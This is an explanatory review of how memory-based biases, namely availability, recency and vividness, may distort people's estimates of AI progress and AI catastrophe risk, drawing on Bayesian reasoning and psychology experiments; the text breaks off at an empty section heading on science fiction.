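# How memorable events shape judgments of AI risk and AI progress

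## What it means for memory to distort a judgment about AI

People often judge how likely something is by how easily examples of it come to mind. Someone estimating the local divorce rate, for example, might think of divorced friends. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) named this shortcut the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common events leave more examples in memory than rare ones do. It goes wrong when an example is easy to recall for another reason, such as a film or a frightening headline. Beliefs about artificial intelligence may be prone to such errors, because most people learn about AI progress through a string of events (a model release, a viral clip, a lawsuit), and nobody can look up when human-level AI will arrive or the chance that it will end badly.

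Suppose someone expects human-level AI, a system that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, in about 20 years. They then watch a company demonstrate a new system that holds a spoken conversation, repairs a computer program and plans a trip without help. By that evening, they expect human-level AI in 10 years. The demonstration was evidence, so some change was justified. The size of the change should depend on what the demonstration proves, and how strongly it impressed them is a poor guide to that.

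### Availability, recency and vividness

That evening the demonstration was recent, vivid, and easy to recall. These properties often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

Availability concerns only how easily instances come to mind, and they need not be recent or dramatic to do so easily. For example, words that begin with K come to mind more easily than words with K as the third letter, though a typical text has about twice as many of the latter. *I did it before, so I can do it again(?)* points out that having an example in memory is also different from retrieving it easily. Someone may recall a past success only with difficulty, and that difficulty may itself make them less hopeful of succeeding again.

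The recency effect is the tendency to give recent events more weight than their evidence justifies. It can occur even when the events are undramatic and people haven't forgotten the earlier ones. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022) showed 151 people colored beads, one at a time, from a hidden box that held mostly blue or mostly green beads. After each bead, people estimated the probability that the box was mostly blue or mostly green. Every bead stayed on the screen. Some sequences contained the same beads in reverse order, and people ended up surer of the right box when the beads supporting it came late. The researchers modeled this with a formula in which each new bead reduces the weight of all the earlier ones. In their simulations, each new bead multiplied that weight by 0.88, so the first of eight beads counted about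 41% as much as the last.

Vividness is how concrete, emotional and easily pictured a piece of information is, apart from what it proves. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, gave the example of a house fire: seeing a house burned down does more to a person's estimate of such accidents than reading about a fire in the local paper. The two fires could have happened on the same day. (A widely used definition by the psychologists Nisbett and Ross counts closeness in time as part of vividness, which lets recency in by the back door.)

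Vividness can affect judgments without working through memory. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) describes an experiment in which photographs made arguments easier to recall and also changed people's judgments, but in the analysis the easier recall did not explain the change. Vividness can also leave judgments unchanged. In *A Terrible Future*, people who imagined a future terrorist attack in detail rated terrorism no riskier than a comparison group did, perhaps because everyone already had such pictures in mind.

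A film about a murderous computer can stay vivid and easy to recall thirty years after someone saw it, while a table of AI test scores published this morning is recent but dull.

### Learning from an event and overreacting to it

None of this makes the viewer's jump an error. A new model is something people remember, but it is also an observation about the world, and a sensible person learns from observations. The usual standard for how much to learn is Bayes' rule. In its odds form:

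odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 means the observation is no evidence either way, however exciting it was.

As an example of the rule with invented numbers, suppose the viewer considers only two possibilities, fast progress with human-level AI 8 years away and slow progress with it 23 years away. If the viewer gives fast progress a 20% chance, the average estimate is 20 years. Suppose also that a demonstration this good had a 60% chance of appearing under fast progress and a 30% chance under slow progress. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which moves the odds of fast progress from 1:4 to 2:4. The viewer's belief in fast progress rises to 33%, and the average estimate falls to 18 years.

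But the company chose which recording to show, and if it had many to pick from, it might have found an impressive one whether progress was fast or slow. If the chances of finding one were 0.9 under fast progress and 0.8 under slow, the likelihood ratio is only 1.125. The viewer's belief in fast progress rises to 22%, and the average estimate barely moves, to 19.7 years. To bring the estimate down to 10 years, that belief would have to reach about 87%. This requires a likelihood ratio of 26, and it is hard to think of a product demonstration that much more probable under fast progress than under slow.

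People sometimes overreact to evidence, changing a belief by more than the likelihood ratio warrants, and sometimes underreact, changing it by less. In *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, participants treated sources that were right 55% of the time as if they were right 62% to 73% of the time, depending on the experiment. They overreacted, using likelihood ratios of roughly 1.7 to 2.7 when the correct ratio was 1.2.

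Tversky and Kahneman describe an urn problem that shows the opposite error. The urn holds red and white balls, two thirds of one color and one third of the other. One person draws five balls, four red and one white, while another draws twenty, twelve red and eight white. Most people find the five balls more convincing evidence that the urn is mostly red. But each red ball doubles the odds and each white ball halves them, so the five balls are weaker evidence, giving odds of 8 to 1 compared with 16 to 1 for the twenty. People also tend to give odds far less extreme than the correct ones in problems like this, so they can favor the weaker evidence and still adjust their beliefs too little.

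Under Bayes' rule, the absence of impressive demonstrations is also evidence. If the chance of seeing one is 0.6 when progress is fast and 0.3 when it is not, seeing none should lower the belief in fast progress from 20% to 12.5%. But people rarely remember days without announcements, and a person who updates only on the demonstrations will grow more confident that progress is fast whether or not it is.

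The viewer should have expected a 36% chance of a demonstration, which would raise their probability to 33%, and a 64% chance of none, which would lower it to 12.5%. The average of those two results, weighted by their chances, is the 20% the viewer started with. In general, a consistent person's present probability equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) applied this to a familiar pattern, in which people who had not worried about an AI catastrophe become much more worried when a new model comes out. They may be learning something if they had not expected AI to improve so soon, but if they had expected it, they should already have had most of the worry. The same rule implies that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their own probability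 for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold.

Carlsmith's worked example used GPT-6, which had not yet been released. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. That person should already put the chance of catastrophe at 42%. If they instead say 10% now and jump to 50% after finding GPT-6 scary smart, their estimate has risen fivefold because of an event they thought 80% likely. Under the rule, a fivefold rise should have at most a 20% chance of happening. The person's estimates are therefore inconsistent, though the mistake may be in the original 10%.

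Carlsmith admits to a similar distortion. In April 2023, a research paper described 25 AI characters who lived in a simulated environment and held a Valentine's Day party. The paper shifted Carlsmith's gut feeling toward the idea that we live in a simulation, even though Carlsmith would already have given a very high probability to seeing such a thing some day.

Carlsmith mostly trusts the alarmed reaction up close over the calm one at a distance, because the later self has more data, but concedes that people with a phobia of flying should not raise their estimate of the odds of a crash now merely because they will panic on the plane. Researchers studying these jumps in belief therefore can't easily tell whether a jump that is too large for the new evidence is an overreaction or a late correction of years of underreaction.

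Scott Alexander's blog post *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (Astral Codex Ten, January 2024) argues that a dramatic event should usually change a probability estimate only slightly. Suppose someone thinks the chance per decade of a pandemic starting with a laboratory leak is equally likely to be 33% or 10%, which averages to about 21%. Learning that one such pandemic had happened should raise the estimate only to 27.5%, and if a 27.5% risk justifies banning dangerous research, a 21% risk probably does too. Alexander accepts a large change when the event exposes a flaw in the reasoning behind the old estimate, or when the person had thought the event close to impossible. These exceptions matter for AI, because someone who had confidently said that no machine would ever write a working program should have changed their view substantially when one first did.

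Giving recent events more weight can also be reasonable. In *Psychological AI* (2023), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer describes a parent who knows that, among many hundreds of children, one has had an accident in the river and a dozen have fallen from trees. Yesterday a crocodile ate a neighbor's child in the river. By the total count, the river is still the safer place to play, but it has probably become more dangerous. Gigerenzer also reports that predicting doctor visits for flu by repeating last week's figure gave an average error of 9%, against 20% for Google Flu Trends, which Google's engineers had built from an analysis of 50 million search queries. *Dissociable encoding of evolving beliefs and momentary belief updates* adds a mathematical argument that when the source of the evidence can change without notice, the ideal strategy gives later evidence more weight.

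AI changes quickly, so last month's model is a better guide to what AI can do today than one from three years ago. But the viewer's question was about a date many years away, and in the flu forecasts the advantage of recency faded in those made only three to four weeks ahead.

Gigerenzer goes further and argues that Bayesian calculation suits only closed problems, in which every possibility is known in advance. Bayes' rule would give a parent the right answer about a crocodile moving in only if the parent had already given that possibility some small probability. This is a fair objection to taking the numbers above literally, since nobody knows the true likelihood ratio of a product launch. But it still helps to ask how probable the launch would have been if progress were slow, because a person who doesn't ask can't tell a strong impression from strong evidence.

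### Hype, doom and neglect

People can misjudge AI in several ways. Hype here means overestimating what AI can do, how soon it will do it or how much good will come of it. Doom means overestimating the probability of catastrophe, though the right probability may itself be high. Neglect means giving too little weight to a real change or danger because nothing brings it to mind.

Availability could produce all of these. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people dwell on very good outcomes, like winning a sweepstake, and very bad ones, like a plane crash, which makes both seem likelier than they are. When people can't think of a plausible way for an event to happen, they treat it as impossible or nearly so. Tversky and Kahneman quote the geographer Robert Kates on managers of flood plains, who seemed to believe they needed to worry only about losses no larger than those from recent floods. Remembering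 those floods led the managers to prepare for disasters of that size and neglect larger ones.

The errors can also reinforce one another. The viewer who now expects human-level AI in 10 years may become excited, frightened or both. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that a compelling story makes other stories harder to think of, particularly ones with a different ending. Someone absorbed by the idea of a robot uprising may pay little attention to a harm that builds slowly and never makes the news.

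### What each kind of evidence can establish

To show that an event distorted a belief, a researcher has to show that the belief changed, that the event caused the change, and, hardest of all, that the change was larger than the event justified.

Laboratory experiments come closest to showing that memory has distorted a judgment, because anyone can count the words in a text and see that an answer is wrong. They are less effective at isolating the mechanism. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, pooled the research and found a medium-sized effect of felt ease on judgment, but they argue that ease alone may not fully explain the classic results. Forecasting AI also differs from counting words. Most important decisions, as Tversky and Kahneman wrote, depend on unique events, whose true probabilities nobody can measure.

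In a survey experiment, researchers randomly choose who sees a story or headline, so they can be confident about what caused a difference in the answers. But they usually cannot tell whether the story misled its readers or taught them something. Some experiments also measure attitudes toward a product or a habit rather than estimates of risk. For example, across 43 experiments, Blondé and Girandola found that vivid messages moved attitudes by about 0.31 standard deviations more than plain ones.

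Checking how a company staged or selected a demonstration helps to estimate the likelihood ratio, but it doesn't show what viewers concluded. Studies of users show what people learn from using AI themselves. But people choose how much to use it, so heavy users may have differed from everyone else before they started.

Forecast records and market prices come with dates and numbers, so researchers can also test them for overreaction and underreaction. If forecasts regularly jump after a release and then slide back, the forecasters were probably overreacting. If the forecasts keep moving in the same direction, the forecasters were probably underreacting. But all AI forecasts concern a single history, so a series of revisions in one direction may reflect a series of real surprises rather than underreaction. Market prices have the advantage that traders lose money when they are wrong, but a share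 price reflects interest rates and the fortunes of one company as well as beliefs about AI.

Opinion polls cover the wider public, but they mostly measure how worried people are, and other events between polls can also affect the answers. Counts of news stories measure what people could have read, which can differ from what they came to believe.

What people do after disasters, such as buying flood insurance, is evidence of beliefs they hold strongly enough to spend money on. This evidence comes from hazards with long records, so it applies to AI only by analogy. Policy histories are the hardest evidence to interpret. Alexander observes in Astral Codex Ten that Hollywood insiders knew about widespread sexual abuse before the accusations against the producer Harvey Weinstein, and that the scandal mattered because it let people who already agreed act together. An AI accident could likewise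 lead to a burst of lawmaking while changing very few minds.

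## Laboratory experiments on ease of recall

### Letters and famous names

The finding about words with K came from an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of a word. People also estimated the ratio. All five consonants appear more often in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, and the median estimate for every letter was that it appears twice as often in first place as in third. In another version, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

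Tversky and Kahneman blamed the availability heuristic, which works only if people can sense how easily they could recall things. A separate experiment suggests they can. In it, 28 people had seven seconds to estimate how many flowers, Russian novelists or members of other categories they could name in two minutes. For some categories, they spent two minutes naming items instead of estimating. Across 16 categories, the average estimates and the average numbers named had a correlation of 0.93, out of a maximum of 1.

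The choice of letters is a weakness. Only eight consonants appear more often in third place than in first, and the researchers took their five from those eight. A participant could get all five wrong without trying to recall any words, just by assuming that consonants appear more often in first place, which is true of most consonants.

The experiment with names avoids that problem. People listened to a recording of 39 names, read out one every two seconds. Some of the names were very famous (Richard Nixon, Elizabeth Taylor) and others less so (William Fulbright, Lana Turner). Two of the recordings had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and two had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people who judged whether their recording had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Another 86 people wrote down all the names they could remember. On average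 they recalled 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others.

Those recall figures show that fame made names more memorable, but they leave the cause of the error unclear. Someone who remembers twelve women and eight men can compare the two numbers and conclude that there were more women, regardless of how easy the remembering felt. The letter study has the same problem, since a person who thinks of nine words starting with K and two with K in third place could be going by those counts. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, pointed out that nearly all the classic studies had this flaw. If people go only by the content of what they recall, the availability heuristic is close to a truism, because every judgment depends on what comes to mind.

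If people judge AI risk by what they recall, someone who can list twelve ways for AI to go wrong should be more worried than someone who can list two. If they judge it by how easily they recall it, the person with two could be more worried, provided those two came to mind at once and the other person struggled to think of the last few.

### Six examples or twelve

Schwarz and colleagues needed a task in which recalling more would also feel harder, so they asked people to recall examples of their own assertiveness. In pretests, most people could easily describe eight or nine times they had been assertive, but found it very difficult to get past ten. The researchers therefore asked 40 women at a German university for either six or twelve examples. Half of the women described assertive behavior and half described unassertive behavior. They all then rated how assertive they were.

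Women who described six examples of their own assertive behavior rated their assertiveness 6.3 out of 10 on average, while those who described twelve rated it 5.2. If they had judged by content, twelve examples should have made them feel more assertive than six. Unassertive examples had the opposite effect, with an average rating of 5.2 after six and 6.2 after twelve. As a result, women who listed twelve unassertive examples considered themselves more assertive than women who listed twelve assertive ones.

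Chance alone would produce a pattern this strong about 7% of the time, above the usual 5% cutoff. Schwarz and colleagues repeated the experiment with 158 students and found the same pattern, this time below the cutoff, though the differences were only about half a point on a nine-point scale. People who had to find twelve examples might have ended with weak ones that diluted the rest, so two judges rated the last two examples from a sample of the students. Those from the lists of twelve were at least as strong as those from the lists of six.

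A third experiment tried to separate the feeling of ease from everything else about the task. The researchers had 78 women listen to meditation music through headphones while recalling their examples. They told some that the music helped people remember being assertive, and others that it helped people remember being insecure. A woman who easily recalls six assertive occasions and thinks the music is helping has no reason to take the ease as a sign of her character. When the music could not explain how the recall felt, the women rated themselves as more assertive after six assertive examples (5.6) than after twelve (4.5), as before. When it could, the order reversed, with ratings of 3.9 after six and 4.8 after twelve.

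This reversal is the best evidence in the paper that the feeling itself mattered, because the women were doing the same recall task in both cases. But each group had only nine or ten women, and in this experiment they did not find twelve examples reliably harder to recall than six. *The availability heuristic revisited* (Wänke, Schwarz and Bless, 1995) used the same method for estimates of frequency, which are closer to the original letter problem. The 28 participants gave the lowest estimates when they believed an irrelevant detail of the setting was helping them recall, and the highest when they believed it was getting in their way.

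Rothman and Schwarz (1998), in *Constructing perceptions of vulnerability*, applied the method to heart disease. They asked people to recall either three or eight of their own behaviors that raised their risk, or three or eight that lowered it. People found it easier to recall three than eight. Those who did not see heart disease as relevant to themselves felt more vulnerable after recalling three risky behaviors than after recalling eight, and safer after recalling three protective ones than after recalling eight. These were the people with no family history of the disease, according to a review by Okuhara, Ishikawa and colleagues (2017), *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*. People who did see it as relevant showed the opposite pattern, feeling more vulnerable after recalling eight risky behaviors than after recalling three. The researchers concluded that a personal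 stake makes people examine what they recall, while people without one go by how easy the recall felt.

If this pattern applied to AI, people who don't expect AI to affect their own lives would be swayed most by an easily remembered example. But later research does not clearly support the pattern. Weingarten and Hutchinson pooled the experiments on this topic and found that asking for few examples rather than many had, if anything, a slightly larger effect on people who were more involved in the subject. The effect was much smaller among people with firm attitudes or expertise. Someone with a settled opinion about AI is therefore probably less easily influenced in this way than someone who has hardly thought about it.

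Other researchers have measured ease without manipulating it. *I did it before, so I can do it again(?)* describes a study by MacLeod and Campbell, who timed how long people took to remember an instance of some event, such as a mutual attraction. The longer people took, the less likely they thought the event was to happen to them in the next six months. But age alone could produce this result, because older people tend to recall the details of their lives less readily and may also have lower expectations.

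### Does felt ease explain the effect?

Weingarten and Hutchinson analyzed 263 studies from 142 papers. In the conditions meant to reproduce the 1991 result, asking people for few examples, rather than many, shifted their judgments by about half a standard deviation (a correlation of 0.25).

To find out how much of this came from felt ease, they used the studies that had also asked people how easy the recall was. They estimated how strongly the task changed felt ease, and how strongly felt ease was related to the final judgment among people who had done the same task. Multiplying the two gives the part of the effect that passes through ease:

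total effect = (task → felt ease) × (felt ease → judgment) + everything else

The part of the effect that passed through felt ease averaged 0.114, and the rest was 0.105. Ease accounted for a smaller share under other reasonable assumptions, and the researchers estimated that share at one third to one half. They also assumed that felt ease causes the judgment, although no one had randomly assigned people to feel that recall was easy or hard.

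The "everything else" part of the effect is puzzling. If people had simply been counting their examples, twelve would have persuaded them more than six, but this part went the other way. Perhaps people struggling for a twelfth example start to think of counterexamples, or perhaps easy recall makes them more confident in the examples they have found.

Ease of recall seemed to matter less when people judged something other than what they had been recalling. In one experiment, people listed good or bad things about New York and then said how far away the city felt. Across studies of this kind, the part of the effect that operated through ease of recall was not reliably different from zero. Someone who remembers a chatbot's embarrassing mistakes and then estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe is also judging something other than what they recalled.

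The larger dispute is about whether the effect exists. Studies that find no effect often go unpublished, so an average of the published ones can be too high. Weingarten and Hutchinson estimated that correcting for this would lower the correlation from 0.25 to between 0.16 and 0.19, still clearly above zero. *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a reanalysis on Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychology, puts the correlation at about zero.

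Both analyses adjusted for selective publishing. A small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, so if only significant results get published, the small studies will show larger effects than the big ones. Both therefore drew a line through the results and extended it to an imaginary study so large that chance plays no part. Weingarten and Hutchinson gave every result the same weight. The reanalysis gave larger studies more weight, and the estimate fell to 0.006, with a margin of error from about −0.04 to 0.05. It also traced much of the original estimate to seven results from groups of fewer than ten people. Six of those came from a single dissertation on 198 children, whose results had gone into the database in small subgroups.

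Weingarten and Hutchinson had found that leaving out this dissertation, together with some very large studies, hardly changed the average. But this average was not corrected for unpublished studies, so their check does not answer the objection. Replication Index also examined 128 published tests of the effect and found that 83% were statistically significant. The spread of the results, however, implied that only about 8% of all the tests researchers had run would have been significant.

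These corrections are imperfect, and large new experiments are a better guide. Yeager and colleagues (2019) repeated the assertiveness study with 1,325 people and found no significant effect. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer repeated it with 661 people in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* and also found no significant effect. They also ran experiments on how confident eyewitnesses were in identifying a suspect. In three of their four studies, the task changed how difficult the recall felt, but they found no evidence that it changed people's confidence or their ratings of their own assertiveness.

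So the claim that people treat the feeling of ease as evidence is doubtful, at least for judgments about their own character, though it may hold for other judgments. Replication Index considers some exceptions plausible, including judgments of how expensive a store is and how much to pay for a trip to England. People have known themselves for years but may have no settled opinion about a store. Most people have no settled opinion about the probability of an AI catastrophe either, so the feeling of ease might influence that judgment more, but this is a guess from a few exceptions.

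The result of the famous-names experiment holds whichever side of this dispute is right. Most people misjudged the recordings in favor of the names that were easier to remember, whether they relied on how easily the names came to mind or on how many they recalled. Either process could distort a belief about AI.

Memory may also affect how important a subject seems. In *Memory accessibility as a cue for perceived importance*, Murphy, Stefanidi and Brewer (2025) had 103 students study 20 scientific theories. The students later saw each definition, tried to recall the theory's name, and rated its importance from 0 to 100. The average rating was 67 for theories they could name and 61 for those they could not. The gap was about five points after adjusting for how familiar each theory had been beforehand, and about half that in a second experiment. The researchers did not control which names people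 remembered, so something else about a theory may have made it both memorable and important to a particular student. If the effect is real, an AI harm without a well-known name could get somewhat less attention as a result.

### Judged causes of death

People's estimates of common dangers provide a test closer to real life. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), participants thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. They also thought that homicide was more common than suicide, though suicide was twice as common. In general, they overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones.

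The usual explanation is that people hear and talk more about murders than about suicides. But this doesn't explain what people retrieve from memory when asked about a cause of death, and psychologists have proposed several answers.

Someone asked whether heart attacks or car crashes kill more people might count how many of their relatives, friends and colleagues died of each. This is a fairly sensible method, since the people someone knows are a rough sample of the population. It works poorly for rare causes such as botulism, because hardly anyone knows a person who died of them.

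People might also judge from a rough sense of how often they have come across each cause of death, without recalling individual cases. Errors in that sense may pull their estimates toward the middle of the range. Suppose the middle is 1,000 deaths a year and people move every figure halfway toward it on a logarithmic scale. A cause that kills 10 people would then seem to kill 100, and one that kills 100,000 would seem to kill 10,000. Psychologists call these regressed frequencies. They would explain why people overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones, even if vivid memories played no part. But they can't explain the error about homicide, because the same rule would shrink a 16-fold difference to fourfold and a twofold difference to about 1.4-fold, but would never put the rarer cause ahead.

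The psychologists Ralph Hertwig, Thorsten Pachur and Stephanie Kurzenhäuser tested these ideas against each other in 2005 and found support both for recall from one's social circle and for regressed frequencies.

A third possibility is the affect heuristic, in which people judge a danger to be greater the worse it makes them feel. Murder, for example, may seem common because it is horrifying. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012) compared this idea with the availability heuristic, using students' judgments of different cancers and of a wider range of causes of death. Overall, recall of cases in their own social circles best explained the students' answers. Feelings had more influence when the students judged how risky something seemed, or how much it was worth spending to prevent a death, than when they judged how many people died. What they had come across in the media made very little difference.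 That result may not apply to AI catastrophes, because students often know someone who has had cancer but don't know anyone who has been through an AI catastrophe.

More recent work treats a judgment of probability as a small mental survey. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, give the example of someone at a village fair who wonders whether they can knock a coconut off a stick with one throw. They might remember earlier throws, or picture several throws and see what happens in each. If they then used the raw proportion, one remembered success would make them certain of succeeding, and an event they had never seen or imagined would have a probability of zero. People don't usually think like that. Someone who has lost the lottery every week for years still knows that they could win. Zhu and colleagues therefore propose that people hedge:

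estimated probability = (cases where it happened + β) / (all cases + 2β)

Here β measures how much people hedge. If β is 1, a single remembered success gives an estimate of two thirds. The formula pulls estimates away from 0% and 100%, so it also makes rare events seem more common and common events less so.

Ease of recall affects which cases people consider when they estimate how common something is. In another experiment, people estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" would appear in four pages of a novel, and how many seven-letter words with N as the sixth letter. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" also has N as its sixth letter, but people gave a higher number for "ing" because that ending makes words easier to think of.

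Pedro Bordalo and colleagues (2023), in "Memory and Probability", add that a question brings to mind experiences that resemble it, and that these make other relevant experiences harder to recall, which psychologists call interference. As a result, people can overestimate the probability of an unlikely event when a question mentions it, and fail to consider the same event when nothing does.

### A risk that nobody has seen happen

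Nobody can recall an AI catastrophe, so these explanations have to be extended to cover one. The following predictions are based on them.

For an event without precedent, people have to go by the stories they can construct. An experiment by Tversky and Kahneman shows how this can mislead even when there is nothing to remember. They showed 54 people two patterns of X's, one with three rows of eight and the other with nine rows of two, and asked how many paths ran from top to bottom using one X in each row. The two patterns have exactly the same number, 512. But 46 people saw more paths in the pattern with three rows, and the median estimates were 40 and 18. The short paths are easier to picture. In the same way, people may overlook AI disasters that would take many small steps, compared with those that take a few obvious ones. (Experiments in which people imagine such events are the subject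 of the next section.)

An experiment could test whether people judge AI risk by how easily ideas come to mind or by the content of those ideas. Researchers could ask one group for two ways that AI might cause a catastrophe and another group for ten. The second group should think a catastrophe less likely if people go by ease, because ten ways are hard to find, but more likely if they go by content. Given the failed replications, it would be surprising if the second group's estimates were much lower.

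Someone who judges risks by counting victims in their social circle will find none for either an AI catastrophe or an asteroid strike, so this method cannot tell them which is likelier. They must either use some other clue or dismiss both, and the likely error is to neglect the risk. A shocking news story would not change the count. A friend who lost money to a scammer with a cloned voice might make AI fraud seem more common, but fraud is a different harm from a catastrophe.

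If people's estimates drift toward the middle of the range, they will overestimate the risk of an AI catastrophe when it is tiny and underestimate it when it is large. A single striking event should hardly affect their estimates. But this explanation assumes that people have some experience of how often an event happens, and they have no such experience with AI catastrophes.

Under the affect heuristic, dread can make a risk seem high even to people who have never experienced the event. The heuristic can also make estimates too high or too low. A film about a murderous machine could raise someone's estimate of AI risk without giving them any evidence, and a charming voice assistant could lower it, even if the assistant showed that AI had become more capable and perhaps more dangerous.

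Suppose someone considers ten cases of powerful new technologies, none of which ended in catastrophe. With β at 1, the formula from Zhu and colleagues puts the estimated risk of catastrophe at 1/12, or about 8%. Zhu and colleagues also estimated β from how often English texts use phrases for different probabilities, and got 0.27, which gives about 2.6%. If the person considers only three cases, the estimates rise to 20% and 7.6%. None of these numbers depends on any fact about AI, so someone who has barely thought about the subject and puts the risk at a few percent may be expressing little more than a reluctance to say zero.

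If two of the ten cases are disasters the person has imagined, the estimate with β at 1 rises from 8% to 25%. The wording of the question can also change the estimate. "A catastrophe caused by AI" and "a catastrophe caused by AI through a cyberattack, an engineered virus or anything else" describe the same event, but the longer version prompts people to think of particular kinds of cases. Zhu and colleagues note that naming examples in this way tends to raise estimates when the examples bring cases to mind easily, and can lower them when the examples are obscure.

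If memories also compete, a person's everyday experience of AI matters too. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for two years has hundreds of uneventful memories of it, and these may make it harder to recall the one frightening scenario they once read about. A question about human extinction could remind them of it. So the same person might not mention AI when asked to list the greatest dangers in the world, but give a high probability a few minutes later when a researcher asks whether AI could wipe out humanity.

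## Experiments with vivid scenarios, fiction and headlines

### Imagining an event

People who can't recall an AI catastrophe can still imagine one, and imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. He reported in 1978 that people tended to give better odds to the winner they had imagined. They had learned nothing about the candidates from the exercise, so by Bayes' rule their estimates should not have changed.

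Kahneman and Tversky coined the term "simulation heuristic" for judging how likely an event is by how easily one can picture it happening. Unlike the availability heuristic, it doesn't require remembering an example.

If people judge how likely something is by how easily they can imagine it, struggling to imagine it should make it seem less likely. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested this in 1985 by telling students about an invented disease said to be spreading on campus. Some students read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who only read about them. Trying to imagine the obscure symptoms made students think they were less likely to catch it.

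A campaigner who asks people to picture an unfamiliar kind of AI catastrophe, such as a slow loss of human control over the economy, could therefore make that catastrophe seem less likely. This is an extrapolation, and the terrorism experiment in *A Terrible Future* showed that imagining an event doesn't always change estimates of its likelihood, even when the event is easy to imagine.

### The dispute over vividness

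People usually read about or watch an AI catastrophe that someone else has imagined, rather than imagining one themselves. It is less clear that a vivid account persuades them more than a dull one.

In 1982, the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed experiments on vividness and found little support for a general effect on judgment. The main exception was stories about individuals, which often outweighed statistics. Taylor and Thompson suggested that laboratory experiments might miss the effect because participants have to pay attention to whatever the researcher provides, whereas newspaper readers can skip a dull article and read a vivid one. Blondé and Girandola's much later review found more support for an effect, but it covers attitudes rather than estimates of risk.

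In *Facts Tell, Stories Sell?*, Vandeberg, Meppelink and colleagues (2022) tested whether stories persuade people by making information easier to recall. They had 418 people in the United States and Britain each read one of four texts of about 1,650 words on childhood vaccination. Two texts supported vaccination and two criticized it. In each pair, one told a personal story and the other presented facts. Readers found the stories more absorbing, but they did not find the information in them easier to recall, and the stories did not change how risky they thought vaccines or measles were. The side the text took did make a large difference, with readers of the critical texts rating the risk of side effects at 3.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.3 among readers of the supportive ones.

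People in this experiment answered soon after reading, when even a dull text is fresh in memory, so a story might still have an advantage weeks later. Most already had opinions about vaccines. In a second experiment, with 403 people, people's earlier opinions predicted their attitudes after reading, but the format did not.

### Headlines and stories about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. A control group saw no headlines, while everyone else saw five, each with a few lines of text. One group read about AI causing a catastrophe, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep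 the writing style the same across groups.

The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. These changes are small, and the question was ambiguous. Participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a harm, but someone could reasonably believe that AI is capable of causing a catastrophe and still think one improbable. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

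The experiments mainly tested a common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. In the second experiment, people who saw the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance after the adjustment. But they also rated those harms as slightly more likely. Neither difference appeared in the third and largest experiment, where people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had seen.

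So reading about doom doesn't seem to make individuals neglect other risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a focus on doom could still lead institutions to neglect them, because institutions have to choose what to fund and regulate.

Because the control group read nothing, these experiments can't separate the effect of the headlines' vividness from the effect of their content. If readers learned something new from a headline, such as that prominent scientists fear extinction, part of the increase was justified.

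In 2023, a team of researchers came closer to isolating the effect of vividness by writing pairs of short stories about AI risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. One story in each pair followed a single victim, while the other gave statistics on the size of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after. Both kinds of story raised concern, but the victim stories raised it more. Readers also found the victim stories more vivid, and in the researchers' analysis this explained the difference in concern.

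This reaction can be reasonable, even though one victim shows only that a harm can happen, while statistics show how common it is. The researchers measured concern, and a person can care more about a harm after seeing what it does to someone, without thinking it any more common. The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, is harder to defend as a source of learning because it described something that had not happened. The other stories came from news reports.

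Telling people that a danger is close had less effect. UC Merced describes a March 2024 experiment in which people read that AI able to replace many kinds of workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those told it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those told it was far away.

### Science fiction and "killer robots"

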